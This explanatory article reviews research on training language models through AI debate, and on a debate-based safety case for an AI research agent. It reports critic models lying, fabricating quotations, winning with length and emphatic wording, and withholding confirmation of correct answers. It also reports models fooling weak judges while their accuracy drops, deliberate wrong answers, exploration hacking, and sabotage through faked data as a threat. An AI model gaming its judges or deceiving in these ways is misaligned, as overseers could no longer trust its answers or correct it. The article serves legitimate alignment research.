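In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues the client's case whether or not the client is innocent. Like a defence lawyer, Bob only has to cast doubt on the case that Alice has to prove. But a defence lawyer may not knowingly lie to the court, whereas Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie, because they discard everything he says. Bob's lies do lasting harm only if they make training worse at rewarding Alice for being right.

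Bob learned some useful habits, such as pointing out steps that Alice had skipped and claims she hadn't justified. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, for instance over whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, since his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's solution.

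In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects everything she writes, f is 0 and r is 1, so J is 0 and she has nothing to gain by being right.

Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though at 150 words Bob began using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. The limits may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

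In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Verifying quotations would have stopped the first trick. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply.

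With the normal judge, a reply made no difference. A right of reply may therefore be worth adding mainly when the critic has learned to make things up and the judge can't catch the fabrications without help.

Kenton and colleagues also tried using the known answers to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. He improved only slowly, though he learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was all he had to do. So he could learn to spot wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. This is a problem for the central claim of AI debate, which depends on the truth being persuasive to the judge as well as discoverable by the debater.

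In a more encouraging test, Alice started with instructions to give wrong answers. She complied at first, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), but training on the judge's verdicts soon overrode the instruction, with or without Bob. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change.

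### Is the judge too weak, or just too far behind?

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model in training). In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asks whether this difference in ability is the cause or whether some judges are just easier to fool. The answer affects the choice of judge, because if the difference is the cause, even an excellent judge will fail once the model overtakes it.

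Wang trained two small Qwen models without a critic on school mathematics problems. The share of the smaller model's answers accepted by a three-billion-parameter judge rose from 57% to 91%, while the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

If the difference in ability determined how quickly training fooled a judge, a judge with a bigger lead over the model should take longer to fool. Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance to test this, and in both, training fooled the judge with the bigger lead sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. How completely training fooled a judge in the end depended more on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one included a judge smaller than the model.

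Even the best of these judges accepted some obvious mistakes. One solution had the right number of pictures drawn by each of three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have pointed this out in one line, and the judge could have checked it by adding three numbers.

### Other attempts to train debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters could help a judge. They trained a small Llama model to argue assigned sides in debates about stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points during training, while training a consultant brought no such gain.

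However, most of debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the judge could read a consultant's case for each answer side by side, even though neither consultant replied to the other. Arnesen and colleagues also measured whether the judge picked the right side, but not whether the model's own answers improved. Kenton and colleagues tested that two years later.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions in front of a weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were right. In longer debates, it learned to agree at first and attack only in its last speech, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

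The model's accuracy on the problems nevertheless kept rising. This can happen as long as the judge rejects right answers less often than wrong ones. If it rejects 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the model is still rewarded more often for right answers than for wrong ones. The verdicts would be useless in court, where most people with a good case would lose, but a developer could train a model on them.

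Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this experiment had largely mastered the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning, which makes the set-up less realistic. Carro and colleagues consider both experiments promising but call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to learn along with Alice. Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics, which did no better than no critic. They report that Gould and colleagues (2026) found that a critic helped but optimising it added little. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best, so their critic could only use tricks the original model might already have produced.

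The 2026 image experiments suggest that it helps to train the judge as well. With a fixed judge, searching harder for persuasive evidence lowered consultancy's accuracy by 3 to 23 percentage points. When the judge was trained too, consultancy did about as well as debate. But that judge learned from the images' true labels, and developers want to use AI debate on questions for which they have no true labels.

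### A safety case that allows for some errors

Even a well-trained model will give some wrong answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out how a developer might argue that such a model is safe to use anyway. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger the sketch considers is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

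The developer would have to show four things:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only in a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps that share small.
4. The agent can't cause a disaster with so few errors.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage needs at least 50 bad actions. The agent would take about ten bad actions, which is too few even if it chose each one to do as much harm as possible. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the errors being accidental. But an average of 1% is also consistent with 99 faultless runs and one in which every action is bad, so developers would need evidence that errors don't cluster like this. Frequent retraining should help, since it leaves less time for a bad run to continue.

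Developers would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, only one false paper in 1,000 would pass three debates. But a paper that exploits a systematic error might pass all three.

The researchers behind the sketch expect random errors to "wash out" during training, as they mostly would with judge A, but they worry about errors like B's. The developer would have to show that people rarely make systematic errors on the questions they judge, and that any AI system standing in for them imitates their judgement faithfully. People have exploitable biases, though in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* those who relied on physical evidence tended to judge more accurately. The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument,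 and suggest comparing people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics.

Debaters also need to try a wide enough range of strategies during training, because reinforcement learning can't reward a strategy that a model never uses. If Bob never mentions a certain kind of flaw, training can't teach him that mentioning it wins. A model might also avoid a strategy on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One proposed check is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking.

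In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the debaters, Alice and Bob, seemed to stop improving against each other about 40% of the way through training. They may have found the best strategies by then, or only the best of those they had tried. Nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out the second possibility, and the researchers call this a major gap.

The sketch is meant for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities instead of looking for a flaw. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have since tested this design with reinforcement learning on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

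*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce risks throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used one to justify releasing a system that already exists. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because it prescribes how to train the model, including during use.

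The researchers say current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. The sketch also covers only low-stakes uses, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. If one wrong action could cause a catastrophe, a 1% error rate would be far too high, and retraining the model afterwards would come too late.

### Lawyers learn from verdicts too

The contrast with courts is weaker than the two-judge example suggests, because verdicts also change lawyers. Lawyers drop arguments that juries dislike, and clients hire lawyers who win.

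However, lawyers learn much more slowly. With Wang's three-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model needed about 1,650 verdicts before the judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. A lawyer with ten jury trials a year sees 300 verdicts in a thirty-year career.

Lawyers also face a new jury in each trial, and the trial judge can exclude an argument that would mislead the jury. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment never changed, so a trick that worked once was likely to work again. Developers can at least change the rules between training runs, as Kenton and colleagues did when they limited the length of critiques.

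Developers' greatest advantage over courts is that they can test debate training on questions with known answers. Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right, so a lawyer who wins more often might be getting better at showing the truth or at hiding it. Kenton and colleagues could tell which was happening by comparing Alice's reward with her accuracy throughout training. Developers could do the same in any training run by including some questions with known answers, and stop if reward rose while accuracy fell.

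Such a test shows less about tasks with no clear right answer, such as open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling sound reasoning from flattery and plausible argument on these tasks than in mathematics. They suggest measuring progress with a stronger AI judge that plays no part in training. The stronger judge would expose tricks that fool only the weaker one, but strong and weak models can share mistakes, and a trick that fooled both would look like progress.
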